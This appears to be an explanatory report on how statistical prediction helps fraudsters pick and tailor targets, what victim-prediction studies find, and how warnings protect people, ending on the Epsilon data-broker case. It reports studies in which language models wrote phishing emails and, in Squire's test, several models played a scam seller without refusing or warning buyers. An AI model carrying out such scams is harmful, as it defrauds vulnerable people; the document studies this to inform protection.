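# Predicting Who Can Be Manipulated: Personalization Models, Fraud and Safeguards

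## How fraudsters choose targets and what prediction changes

Businesses that sell by post, email or app have long used statistical models to estimate how a particular person will react to a particular message. These models turn what the business knows about someone, such as their age, address and recent purchases, into a score. The business then writes to the people who score high, or rewords the message to suit them. Fraudsters also need to find people who will respond to their messages, so the same scores can help them. The scores can also help a bank or a consumer-protection agency decide whom to warn.

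In fraud, the quantity of interest is susceptibility, the chance that a given manipulative message will persuade a given person. It varies with the message and the person's situation. Someone who throws away every lottery letter may still believe a call "from the bank" on the day their card stops working.

American consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission figures that Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) quote in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*. Many victims never report fraud, and the Commission thinks the true losses for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion.

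Most people who receive a fraudulent message ignore it, and few will ever pay. Fraudsters therefore need to sort likely victims from everyone else. Approaching someone who won't pay can waste postage or an hour of a worker's time, and that person may report the message, leading a bank to freeze the account behind it. Prediction can help with selection (choosing whom to approach) and tailoring (choosing what to say to them).

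### When an approach pays

The basic tool for selection is a response model, which marketers also call a propensity model. It estimates P(respond | x), the probability that a person acts on an offer given x, where x stands for everything the sender knows about that person. The sender ranks people by this number and starts at the top. The base rate is the share of the whole population who would pay; precision is the share of the people the model picks who would pay. An approach is worth making when

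precision × gain > cost,

where the gain is what a payer hands over and the cost is the price of contacting one person.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the cost. Suppose that 5,000 of 1,000,000 people would pay $100 if somebody approached them, a base rate of 0.5%. A response model ranks everyone, and its top 50,000 names include 2,000 of the payers, so its precision is 4%, eight times the base rate.

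| Cost per contact (illustrative) | Write to all 1,000,000 | Write to the model's 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | loses $500,000 | earns $150,000 |
| 2 cents | earns $480,000 | earns $199,000 |

At $1 a contact, the fraudster breaks even if one person in a hundred pays. The population as a whole pays at a lower rate than that, while the people on the model's list pay at a much higher one. At 2 cents a contact, the fraudster needs only one payer in 5,000, and the whole population pays at 25 times that rate. Contacting only the people on the list now earns less than half as much as contacting everyone, because the list leaves out 3,000 people who would have paid. Contacting everyone is more profitable below about 32 cents a contact, because the 950,000 people not on the list would pay $300,000 between them and cost less than that to contact.

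At a dollar a contact, the fraud is profitable only with the model, and 2,000 people lose $100 each when the fraudster uses it. At two cents, the fraudster has no use for the model, and 5,000 people lose $100 each. Taking away the model's list therefore prevents all of the harm when a contact costs a dollar, but none of it when a contact costs two cents.

### Why an implausible email can pay

Real frauds rarely take the same effort for every contact. In the advance-fee scam, a stranger emails an offer of a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Sending the email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with each person who replies takes much more. Cormac Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, used this difference to explain the emails' odd wording in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* He started from a catalogue of scam emails in which 51% gave Nigeria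 as the source of the funds and another 34% gave some other West African country. Naming Nigeria is odd because by 2012 the word was close to a synonym for email fraud, and senders who lie about everything else could as easily claim to write from Switzerland.

Sending the email costs almost nothing, but a reply starts a long correspondence that somebody has to conduct by hand, sometimes with phone calls. That work is wasted on anyone who asks questions for a week and then grows suspicious when it is time to wire money. A fraudster who wants to avoid such people should want fewer replies. An absurd story achieves this because anyone who recognises it, searches for it online or mentions it to a sensible relative drops out before taking up the fraudster's time. The people who still answer are the most likely to go all the way, so the fraudster can select targets as a response model would, but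 without any data. Herley grants that a more believable email would bring in more replies and even more eventual payers, but he argues that it would still make less money.

The underlying mathematics is the break-even rule in slightly different dress. Herley calls a person "viable" if an attack on them yields a net profit G, and supposes that an attack on anyone else loses its cost C. Attacking a person with characteristics x makes sense when

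P(viable | x) · G > P(non-viable | x) · C.

Attacking everybody is profitable only when the share of people who are viable targets, d, exceeds C / (G + C). If each contact costs $1 (C) and a victim pays $100, the net gain G is $99 and the threshold is one in a hundred, as in the example above.

When the density d of viable people is below the threshold, the fraudster has to work down a ranked list and stop where profit is highest. That is the point where the share of viable people reached is growing (1 − d)/d · C/G times as fast as the share of non-viable people reached. This factor rises steeply as victims get rarer. Herley works through a case in which the gain G is nine times the cost C and the ranking puts a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy attacks 81.8% of viable people. If one in a hundred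 is viable, it attacks only 34.0% of them. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims by a factor of about 24. When viable people are this rare, most of them are never attacked because finding them would cost the fraudster too much.

A better ranking would help the fraudster, but Herley sees a trap there. An accurate model might need hundreds of known victims to learn from, and where victims are rare those examples are just what a fraudster lacks. He also doubted that criminals would pool their results, since competitors eat into each other's returns. The sucker list is a way around both difficulties. It is a list, traded among fraudsters, of people who have already paid a fraudulent scheme. A buyer gets a small population with a high density of likely payers. Herley himself notes that people who fell for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for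 the follow-up, in which someone offers to recover the lost money. A buyer with other data on the same people also gets training examples. Fraudsters can go to the legitimate market too, as the clients of Epsilon did, the data broker whose staff sold modelled lists to mail fraudsters. (A data broker is a company that collects and sells information about people who are not its own customers.)

Herley's argument is economic, and he did not test one wording against another. The West African emails fit his theory, but they would also fit senders copying whatever template worked last year. Interviews with insiders provide better evidence that fraudsters filter on purpose. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, most of them trafficking survivors who had been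 coerced into working there. In these scams, the worker befriends or courts the target by text for weeks, then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. One survivor described having to extract "key information" in the first few conversations, including job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, after which the team decided whether to continue. Teams looked for money and for signs of susceptibility such as loneliness and low scepticism. They dropped people early if they rarely answered or kept voicing doubts. Gressel and colleagues give the same reason as Herley, which is that building trust takes a lot of labour. The same operations also tailor their approach, using profiles and scripts for particular social vulnerabilities.

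### When conversation gets cheap

If fraudsters have to select targets because conversation takes labour, a machine that can hold the conversation should reduce the need to select. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) drew that conclusion in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, a reply to Herley's puzzle written a few months after chatbots became popular. They argued that fraud had always been limited by the work of talking people into paying, not by the number who answer the first email. With a language model doing the talking, a fraudster can answer the doubtful as well as the gullible, and so can open with a subtler story that draws in many more people. Herley had allowed for this possibility, remarking that when false positives cost nothing "there's little point in restraint", and gave spam as his example.

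Measurements since then support the part about cost. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got a personalised email that an AI tool had researched and written without human help, 54% clicked the link. The share was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for ordinary spam. Researching and writing one personalised email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did it for about four cents. Replacing domains that spam filters had blocked for sending too much added roughly another cent per email.

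The same paper's profit model includes tailoring but not selection. Expected revenue from a person is the money they would lose, times the probability that they click, times the probability that a click turns into money. The first two depend on personal characteristics such as income and gullibility, but the model assumes that the phisher cannot see those characteristics before choosing whom to write to. Even without selection, full automation made a profit in five of the six combinations of wage and conversion rate. Building the tool costs an estimated $16,120 in labour, which the phisher recovers after between 2,859 and 54,123 targets. The conversion rate is the model's weak point, because Heiding and colleagues had no good figure for crime and borrowed one from legitimate marketing. They also left out the time it takes to get from a click to a payment.

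Squire (2026) examined that missing stretch in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. She told ten commercial and open models to play a seller on Facebook Marketplace who is giving away patio furniture and wants a $70 delivery fee in advance, or $35 now and the rest later. This is a common scam, though the instructions never used the word "scam". Other copies of the same model played the buyers. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying up front. Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. At that rate, one $35 payment in some 2,300 conversations would cover the cost of the models.

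How often buyers paid still depended heavily on their susceptibility. Squire wrote four buyer characters, and when the seller model went along with the scam, three of them paid 87% to 92% of the time. The fourth wanted proof that the seller was a person who could be found, and paid 21% of the time. But a fraudster paying a cent and a half per chat has little reason to find out in advance which kind of buyer is writing. These percentages don't show how often human victims would pay, because Squire's instructions told each simulated buyer what would win it over.

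Even if talking to victims costs fraudsters little, other parts of a fraud can still be expensive. Squire's test left out the marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation, and a way to move the money. Satyam and colleagues identify the last of these as the scarce resource. Stolen money usually passes through a mule account, a bank account belonging to someone else, often a person recruited under false pretences. If a fraudster reveals the account number to the wrong person, a bank can shut the account down. This risk has grown because defenders now run chatbots that pose as victims to collect those numbers. In 2012, Herley proposed a similar defence, which was to create plausible fake targets that lower the density of real ones.

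Satyam and colleagues simulated a scammer who watches each conversation for signs of a decoy, updates a belief about who is on the other end, and decides at each step whether to continue or quit. As decoys rise from 5% to 80% of contacts, the share of conversations the scammer abandons rises from under 1% to 77.6%. Average earnings turn negative when decoys make up somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts. That threshold depends on payoffs the researchers largely chose themselves, and on the assumption that everyone who is not a decoy is a potential victim the scammer can talk to at no cost. If some contacts were ordinary time-wasters, fewer decoys would probably be enough to make the scam unprofitable. Either way, the ability to pick out real victims is valuable to a scammer who risks losing an account each time they mistake a decoy for one.

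Skilled people are scarce too. In one division of about 300 staff that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% did the scripted work of finding targets and building trust. Senior specialists handled the final extraction of money, which insiders thought too delicate to automate. If chatbots deliver ten times as many trusting targets to the same few specialists, somebody has to decide which targets the specialists pursue.

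In 2024 and 2025 the insiders also said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model access. Squire's later prices make that doubtful for a three-message sale, but a romance that lasts for weeks uses far more text, and her figures do not show which is cheaper in that case. Quality seems a smaller obstacle than price. In a week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, 46% of participants installed a harmless app when asked by a language model posing as a human friend, compared with 18% when asked by a human partner. But the trial had only 22 participants, and the human partners were briefly trained university staff without a real scammer's experience.

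Suppose, using the invented numbers from earlier, that contact still costs 2 cents per person but the fraudster has the staff or accounts to deal with only 50,000 people. If picked at random, those people would include 250 payers and earn the fraudster $24,000. If picked by the model, they would include 2,000 payers and earn $199,000. Selection therefore earns the fraudster about eight times as much, even at the contact price that seemed to make it pointless. Cheap automated contact reduces the need for selection only to the extent that contact was scarce. A good ranking remains valuable when the limit is follow-up, skilled attention or the risk of detection.

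### Response and susceptibility

A response model can rank people very well and still be a poor guide to who is open to influence. For example, a man who bets on football every Saturday scores high because he will use a free-bet offer if one arrives, but he would have bet anyway. A woman who had stopped betting may score lower, even though she opens the app again only because of the offer.

The quantity that separates them is uplift, the change in a person's behaviour that a message causes, compared with what they would have done without it. In symbols it is

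E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x],

where Y(1) is what the person does if the message arrives, Y(0) is what the same person does if it does not, and E[ · | x] is the average over people with characteristics x. Because susceptibility is about being moved, uplift comes closer to it than response does. It is still not the same thing. An honest reminder produces uplift too, and a high figure for one message need not carry over to another.

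For outright fraud, the two measures are nearly equal, because nobody sends money to a scheme they have never heard of, so Y(0) is close to zero. They differ where people often act unprompted, as in gambling or shopping, and in protection, where the question is whether a warning changes what someone does.

Uplift is harder to estimate than response because no one can observe what the same person does both with and without the message. A response model can learn from old sales records, but *Uplift Regression* (2019) explains that an uplift model has to compare people who got the message with a control group who did not, and that the comparison is only fair if people were assigned to the groups at random. Such a trial costs money because the firm must hold back messages from some customers it would normally contact and spend on others it would normally skip. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) tries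 to reduce this cost.

Even a large trial may give imprecise estimates of how an intervention affects individuals. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York, some of whom were randomly chosen to get extra texts and emails about renewing their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. The researchers then compared ways of choosing whom to remind if only half the students could get reminders. The best policy started with students who had a middling chance of filing on their own and needed only a small push. It captured about 75% of the benefit of reminding everybody. Choosing those least likely to file on their own, the common-sense policy, did very badly. Direct estimates of how much a reminder would help each student were noisy, but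 worked much better when combined with a simple prediction of who would file anyway.

Financial-aid reminders are very different from fraud warnings, so the pattern may not transfer. Still, it gives banks a reason to be cautious about using research on who falls for fraud to send warnings to the customers at highest risk, because those customers may not be the ones a warning would help.

### Manipulation, dual use and safeguards

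Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness in their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons. A friend who points out a loan's hidden fee changes your behaviour for the better without manipulating you. Philosophers do not agree on this definition, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and found no consensus. The main rival definition, from *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), is that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power".

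The two definitions agree on fraud, because a fraud fails if its victim sees through it, but they disagree about open pressure. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts constant nagging and the threat to sulk among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation, and neither is hidden. The same is true of an openly labelled offer that works because its recipient cannot stop gambling. Under the definition based on secrecy, that offer is manipulative only if something about it is concealed, perhaps the score that put the recipient on the mailing list. The definition based on deception and weakness covers the case directly, which is a good reason to prefer it where prediction is involved. Secrecy still matters, since people can hardly guard against a targeting decision they don't know about.

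The same model or data can serve a protective or a harmful purpose without technical change, a property called dual use. Heiding and colleagues point out that the profile an attacker uses to write a convincing email could also be used to teach the person it describes which attacks to watch for, or to adjust that person's spam filter. Similarly, the 50,000 names in the invented example could be used as a mailing list for a fraud or for a warning about it.

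The technology will not separate the two, so rules and barriers around it have to. Purpose limitation forbids using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Access control is a rule or technical barrier that determines who may obtain data, scores or a model. Model-level refusal means that an AI model declines a request it classifies as harmful. In Squire's test, xAI's Grok refused all 120 of its conversations, while five of the other nine models never refused or warned the buyer. Limits on data and access keep the list of targets from a fraudster, which matters most when each approach is expensive or risky. Refusals make the conversation harder to carry out.

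## Studies that predict who will be defrauded, and their use for protection

In the invented example above, people on the model's list were eight times as likely to pay as the population as a whole. Researchers have had much less success predicting real fraud victims. One of the few tests that measured people first and counted frauds afterwards comes from the Health and Retirement Study, in which the University of Michigan has interviewed a large panel of older Americans every two years since 1992.

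### Six questions about money

*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the panel to track how many people reported fraud and test whether a short questionnaire could predict it. The share who said they had been a victim of fraud in the past five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 (347 of 6,920 people) to 10.2% in 2022 (448 of 4,380). The question did not define fraud, so some people may have counted attempts they saw through. If so, more attempts would raise the figure even if no more people lost money.

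The questionnaire is the Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale. Three of its six questions cover how often people feel anxious about everyday financial decisions, how often they wish they had someone to talk to about those decisions, and how often others treat them with less respect when they make them. The other three cover how much they worry that someone will take away their financial freedom, how confident they are in making big decisions, and how often someone has talked them into spending or donating money when they first didn't want to. Each answer scores from 1 to 3, so totals run from 6 to 18.

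The study gave the scale to 1,400 people in 2018, but only 315 of them were asked the fraud question in 2022. After exclusions, 304 remained, and 19 of those (6.25%) reported a fraud. The evidence for prediction is therefore based on 19 cases, far fewer than the thousands of answers that show the rise in reported fraud.

Higher scores in 2018 were associated with higher odds of reporting fraud in 2022, with an odds ratio of 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.15). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Leguizamon and colleagues do not state what increase in score the ratio refers to, but they appear to have used the raw score, in which case each extra point multiplies the odds by 1.62. Their regression adjusted for age, sex, race (White or non-White), years of education and household income, none of which predicted fraud.

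Someone with a 10% risk, about the rate in the whole panel in 2022, has odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111. One more point on the scale multiplies these odds by the ratio, raising them to 0.18, which is a risk of 0.18 / 1.18, or about 15%. About 85 out of 100 such people would still report no fraud. A second point takes the risk to about 23%. The risk would pass 50% only about five points above this person's score, and few people score that high, since the average was 8.6 with a standard deviation of 1.9.

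Leguizamon and colleagues also split the sample into three groups of similar size:

| Score in 2018 | People | Reported fraud in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 103 | 2 (1.9%) |
| 8–9 | 105 | 5 (4.8%) |
| 10–17 | 96 | 12 (12.5%) |

An agency that warned everyone in the top group would have reached 12 of the 19 future victims, along with 84 people who reported no fraud. Its precision would be 12.5%, twice the base rate, though with so few cases the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. A randomly chosen future victim has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who reported no fraud about 70% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of about 0.70), compared with 50% for guessing.

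Some of the scale's success may come from frauds that had already happened. Its last question is close to asking whether anyone has manipulated the person before, and anxiety about money can follow a fraud as well as precede one. The researchers excluded people who dated their fraud before 2018, but participants gave only the year, so a fraud in early 2018 could have come before the questionnaire. This matters little to an agency deciding whom to warn, because a past loss is also a useful warning sign, but it weakens the evidence that feeling vulnerable makes people easier to defraud.

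### Exposure and susceptibility

People lose money to fraud only if a fraudster reaches them and then persuades them. In symbols,

P(victim | x) = P(exposed | x) × P(loses money | exposed, x).

Only the second factor reflects susceptibility. A questionnaire that predicts who will be defrauded could be measuring either factor, since someone who answers every call will speak to more fraudsters than someone who answers none.

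*Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a 2015 survey of 36,202 Chinese households to model separately which households encounter fraud and which of those lose money. Interviewers asked whether the household had encountered fraud in the past year, for example by phone, text message or social app, and if so whether it had lost money. Of the households surveyed, 58.6% had encountered fraud, and 6.05% of those, or 1,284 households, had lost money. The researchers gave 150 facts about each household to a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

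They scored each model by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The exposure model reached 0.727 and the victimhood model 0.565. Both figures overstate how well the models predict, because F1 also rises with the share of positive cases in the data. A model that answered "yes" for every household would score about 0.74 on exposure. For victimhood, Xu and colleagues discarded most of the non-victims to make the two groups equal in size, and answering "yes" for everyone in that balanced sample would score about 0.67. AUC does not depend on the share of positive cases. It was 0.675 for exposure and 0.577 for victimhood, which is little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The victimhood model's precision was 58% in the balanced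 sample, but it would be only about 8% at the real victimhood rate of 6%.

The two stages, meeting fraud and losing money to it, also had different profiles. Respondents from households that met fraud were younger on average than the rest (51.5 against 54.7 years), and their households had about twice the assets. The best single predictor of exposure was the type of residence registration, which in China distinguishes migrants from locals. Among households that met fraud, those that lost money had older respondents than those that did not (53.8 against 51.4 years), and wealth made no significant difference. Older households met fraud less often but lost money more often when they did, so a model that combines the stages would obscure this difference.

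Exposure and susceptibility to fraud require different protection. A phone company that blocks scam calls wants to know who receives them, while a bank that designs a warning wants to know who believes them. Fraudsters choose whom to contact, so they would mostly learn from a model of exposure whom other fraudsters have targeted. They would gain more from a model of susceptibility, but the Chinese data hardly predicted susceptibility.

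Xu and colleagues attribute the weak result to the survey's lack of psychological measures. Another possible reason is that the member who knew most about the household's finances answered for everyone, so the recorded age and attitudes may not be those of the person who lost the money. Susceptibility also depends on the message and the moment, which a survey of household finances does not record.

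### Whose losses enter the data

A predictive model learns from labels, which here are records of who was and wasn't a victim. *Predicting Fraud Victimization Using Classical Machine Learning* (Lokanan and Liu, 2021) uses labels from disciplinary cases against Canadian investment advisers. Lokanan and Liu identified 4,575 victims, but so many records were incomplete that they used data on only 383 people, 289 classed as victims and 94 as non-victims. Their best model got 84% of its predictions right, with an AUC of 0.85.

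That score is by far the highest of the three studies and the least informative. Everyone in the data came from a case against an adviser, so the model had no data on ordinary investors. To balance the two groups, Lokanan and Liu also generated artificial non-victims by blending the characteristics of real ones. The results cover 361 predictions, about 180 of them for non-victims, which is nearly twice the number of real non-victims in the study. The accuracy figure therefore partly measures how well the model classified artificial non-victims.

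The victim profile is also doubtful. Women had about 14 times the odds of being a victim that men had, and retired people had 4.5 times the odds of others, while age made no significant difference. The paper's abstract describes the typical victim as someone with poor financial knowledge who already knows the adviser, but the regression links poor knowledge and a long relationship with the adviser to lower odds.

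Surveys reach ordinary people, but they depend on victims to say what happened. If nobody invents a fraud, a model trained on survey answers learns

P(reports fraud | x) = P(victim | x) × P(reports it | victim, x).

Suppose 10% of both younger and older people are fraud victims, but 80% of the younger victims admit it in a survey and only 40% of the older ones do. The survey will show rates of 8% and 4%. A bank that trained a model on those answers would rate older customers at half the risk of younger ones and send more of its warnings to the younger ones.

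Older victims seem to disclose less (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?*). To get round this, the same researchers surveyed households known to have posted money to fraudsters because the US Postal Inspection Service, the postal service's law-enforcement arm, had intercepted the envelopes. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024), 36% of the 823 respondents aged 60 or over reported no fraud in the past year. Some of them were probably telling the truth, because the person who filled in the form was not always the person who had paid, and some of the payments were more than a year old.

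The more serious problem for prediction is that reported and observed fraud have different risk factors. *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in 934 respondents from those households. Lonelier people reported more frauds, but loneliness had no significant link to the number of intercepted payments. Women and people with less social contact had more intercepted payments but did not report more frauds. Buying lottery tickets and being willing to take financial risks were the only factors that predicted both. A model trained on survey answers could therefore learn to flag lonely people partly because they are more willing to report fraud. The American and Chinese prediction studies both used survey answers as labels.

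### Age, cognition and the kind of fraud

Fraudsters' records avoid the reporting problem, since fraudsters have good reason to count payments correctly. The Postal Inspection Service seized customer databases from four mail frauds that ran between 1999 and 2018. Two sold psychic readings and two announced bogus prizes. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) linked the four databases and found 1,383,755 victims who had made 11.9 million payments. Where the records gave ages, people in their 80s accounted for 15% of victims and 30% of losses.

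Older victims were also more likely to pay again. *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the risk of a further payment was 9% higher for people in their 70s and 80s than for people in their 50s, and 24% lower for people in their 20s. But the databases record payments and not unanswered letters, and *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (National Institute of Justice, 2025) notes that older people may simply have received more letters.

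For online fraud, however, Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that older people are more common among victims than other age groups in their review of 21 studies, *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*. Even among the mail-fraud households that DeLiema and colleagues surveyed, people in their 70s and 80s reported no more frauds than people in their 60s. The researchers had predicted that respondents who spent more time online would report more frauds, but they reported fewer, probably because the sample consisted of people who had fallen for mail fraud.

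Victim profiles vary because different frauds depend on different traits or circumstances in their victims. A bogus prize appeals to people who like to gamble, and DeLiema and colleagues found more frauds among people who played the lottery and those who could not find $2,000 in an emergency. A crooked investment adviser needs clients with savings. Xu and colleagues cite figures from the Chinese company Tencent showing that men were more often the victims of dating and pornography scams. In the seized databases, only 10% of victims had paid both a psychic and a prize scheme, though many may have heard from only one kind. A single "fraud risk" score averages over these differences, which may be one reason such scores predict poorly. For example, in the 2025 study *Personal, environmental and behavioral predictors associated with online fraud victimization among adults*, overconfidence and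 susceptibility to social influence were significant predictors, but the whole model accounted for about 5% of the variation in who became a victim.

Cognitive decline is the most common explanation for susceptibility in old age. Shang and colleagues report that more than 60% of the relevant studies support it. One study they cite found a correlation of −0.30 between overall cognition and susceptibility, which leaves about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. Skeptics reply that experience compensates for some decline, and that older people may become more cautious as their memory gets worse. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, which combined laboratory and real-life measures, suggests that age matters most in combination with lower working memory and APOE4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease.

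Surveys probably understate the role of serious cognitive impairment, because people who have it are less likely to respond. According to *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, about one in 18 cognitively healthy older Americans falls for a fraud each year, and researchers think the rate is much higher among those with impairment. Leguizamon and colleagues suggest that financial vulnerability could also help doctors notice cognitive decline before other signs appear. If so, a fraud-risk score would also be medical information, and its holder would need to protect it as such.

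### Warning people who have already paid

Authorities can also find people at risk without a questionnaire or a model, by looking for those who have already paid a fraudster. The best evidence that this helps comes from a randomised trial with the Postal Inspection Service. Inspectors detain envelopes on their way to a fraudster's address and later return them to the senders. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) reports that the envelope normally comes back with a yellow return-to-sender sticker and no explanation, so the victim may never learn that the prize was a fraud.

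In *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), the researchers divided 2,253 such addresses at random into three groups. One group got only the returned envelope. Another also got a letter from the Inspection Service explaining that they had paid a scam and that more might follow. The last got the letter and five further mailings, two weeks apart, which encouraged them to think of themselves as "fraud fighters". Inspectors then watched for new payments from the same addresses. The 2023 report gives the results:

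| What the household received | Households | Paid again within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Returned envelope only | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% |
| Letter and five further mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

The full set of mailings cut repeat payment by five percentage points (p = 0.029), so roughly 20 households had to receive the set for one to stop paying. The single letter's effect was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The last mailings were still arriving during the monitoring period, and monitoring ended early because the Inspection Service could not fill the airport job of intercepting the mail.

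The trial also bears on whether to concentrate on the people at highest risk, which was a poor policy for student-aid reminders. In this trial, the addresses that also appeared in the old seized databases had the highest risk, and the full set of mailings cut their rate from 31.6% to 25.6%. Among households known to have paid only once, the rate went from 8.9% to 6.5%, a difference of two households. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that long-standing victims can't be helped. They also have the most to lose, since the 9% of victims in the seized records who had paid more than 20 times supplied 62% of the fraudsters' revenue.

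British officials have worked directly from sucker lists. By June 2015, the Scams Team at National Trading Standards, which represents local consumer-protection services in England and Wales, had identified nearly 200,000 people on such lists, and local officers contacted victims to advise them. National Trading Standards' *Vulnerable consumers saved over £5 million* credits the work with saving that amount over three years. In West Yorkshire, where the lists included over 5,000 residents, officers worked with victims one to one and prevented losses of over £1 million, according to the Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *Over £1 million saved from scams and fraudsters* (2018). These figures are much weaker evidence than the American trial because the national total includes predicted savings and neither body had a comparison group to show how many victims would have stopped paying anyway.

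Lists of past payers leave out people whom fraudsters have not yet reached, and a bank's scam-risk score could help protect them. Xu and colleagues propose that banks use models like theirs to find vulnerable customers and block suspicious payments from their accounts, or feed the customer's score into the system that checks each transaction, but they tested neither use. Their victimhood model would be a poor basis for blocking payments because, at a precision of 8%, about 11 of every 12 customers it flagged would not have lost money even after meeting a fraudster.

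A score for the customer makes more sense as one input to a score for the payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large transfer to a new payee has a 5% chance of being a scam. If the customer's score multiplies the odds by 1.62, the chance rises to about 8%. That might justify a phone call where 5% did not, but most of the information would still come from the payment itself. That information would also be available while the customer is being deceived, whereas a questionnaire from four years earlier cannot identify when that is happening.

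### What a fraudster would gain from the same scores

A fraudster who somehow obtained everyone's score on the vulnerability scale could start with the top group, where later fraud was twice as common as in the whole sample. That group's 12.5% rate covers all fraud by anyone over about four years, so a much smaller share would pay in response to one particular approach. But if the doubling carried over to the invented example in which the fraudster can deal with only 50,000 people, choosing them by score instead of at random would raise the number of payers from 250 to 500 and the profit from $24,000 to $49,000.

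Where each failed attempt is expensive, a ranking this weak is nearly useless. In Herley's example where one target in a hundred is viable, a ranking with an AUC of 90% let the fraudster profitably attack about a third of the viable targets. With an AUC of 70%, the fraudster could profitably attack only about one in 500 of them, assuming that scores follow bell curves of the same shape for viable and non-viable targets.

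Fraudsters also already have better, more specific data than any published survey offers, because they record how each person responded to their past letters. Their databases recorded how often each household had paid and how much it had sent, and 28.6% of such households in the trial's control group paid again within four months. The records also show when people become easier to exploit. The average gap between payments shrank from 201 days after the first payment to 20 days among people who had paid more than 20 times.

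The published risk factors add little to this. People who send out fake lottery prizes already know that lonely people and lottery players may be good targets, and the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed were already looking for loneliness and low scepticism. The research might help a new fraudster who has no customer records and has to decide what kind of list to buy from a broker such as Epsilon. Even then, the broker's data on who has answered similar offers would probably be a better guide than the risk factors.

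Individual scores could help fraudsters choose targets. A clinic or bank that used the vulnerability scale would hold a file of named people who had admitted that others talk them into spending money, which a fraudster could not easily learn without talking to each of them. Protective lists are more dangerous still, because fraudsters could use a list of people to warn about mail fraud as a sucker list. The Postal Inspection Service gave the researchers the addresses of mail fraud victims without names and sent them to a secure server. A thief who got that file could also have written to the victims pretending to help with the money they had lost, and they had good reason to expect such a letter.

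## Epsilon, the data broker whose staff sold modelled lists to mail fraudsters

Mail fraudsters learn most from their own records of who has paid. In the United States, commercial data brokers also supplied them with other fraudsters' records for years. Some brokers sold plain lists of names, while Epsilon sold lists generated by a model, which could also identify people who had never answered a fraudulent letter.

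### A list without a model

Richard Guthrie, an Army veteran and widower in Iowa, spent his mornings entering sweepstakes and chatting to telemarketers. By 2004 he was on a list called "Astroluck", with 19,000 other sweepstakes players. In the New York Times investigation *Bilking the Elderly, With a Corporate Assist*, Duhigg (2007) used records from Iowa's attorney general to show that the data company infoUSA had sold this list dozens of times. One buyer was a company that Swiss authorities were prosecuting for a lottery scam. Criminals then phoned Guthrie, posing as government or pharmacy staff who needed his bank details, and emptied his account. His family put the loss at more than $100,000.

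Duhigg also reported that infoUSA advertised a list of 500,000 gamblers over 55 at 8.5 cents a name, and another that described the people on it as "gullible". In a statement carried by Chief Marketer's *InfoUSA Challenges New York Times Facts in Scam Artists Story* (2007), the company denied compiling the lists he named or ever calling anyone gullible. It said that most of the buyers in the article had been customers of a smaller broker it had taken over, and that it had left that line of business because of Iowa's inquiry. The authorities never formally accused infoUSA of wrongdoing.

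Making the Astroluck list required no model. Everyone on it had entered a sweepstake, and buyers guessed that such people would listen to other promises of luck. But a list like this doesn't show whom to call first, and it leaves out everyone who has never entered a sweepstake. It also becomes less useful as the people on it run out of money. Once Guthrie's savings were gone, his grandson took control of his bank account, and callers hung up when Guthrie told them he couldn't buy anything. Mail fraudsters need "a constant flow of new names", according to a Department of Justice newsletter, and a model can find them.

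### How Epsilon made its lists

Epsilon Data Management was one of the largest marketing companies in the world, and its data business had about 2,000 clients at any given time. Dozens of them were frauds, and they bought their lists from the Direct to Consumer Unit, which brought in about 1% of Epsilon's revenue and served companies that advertise by post.

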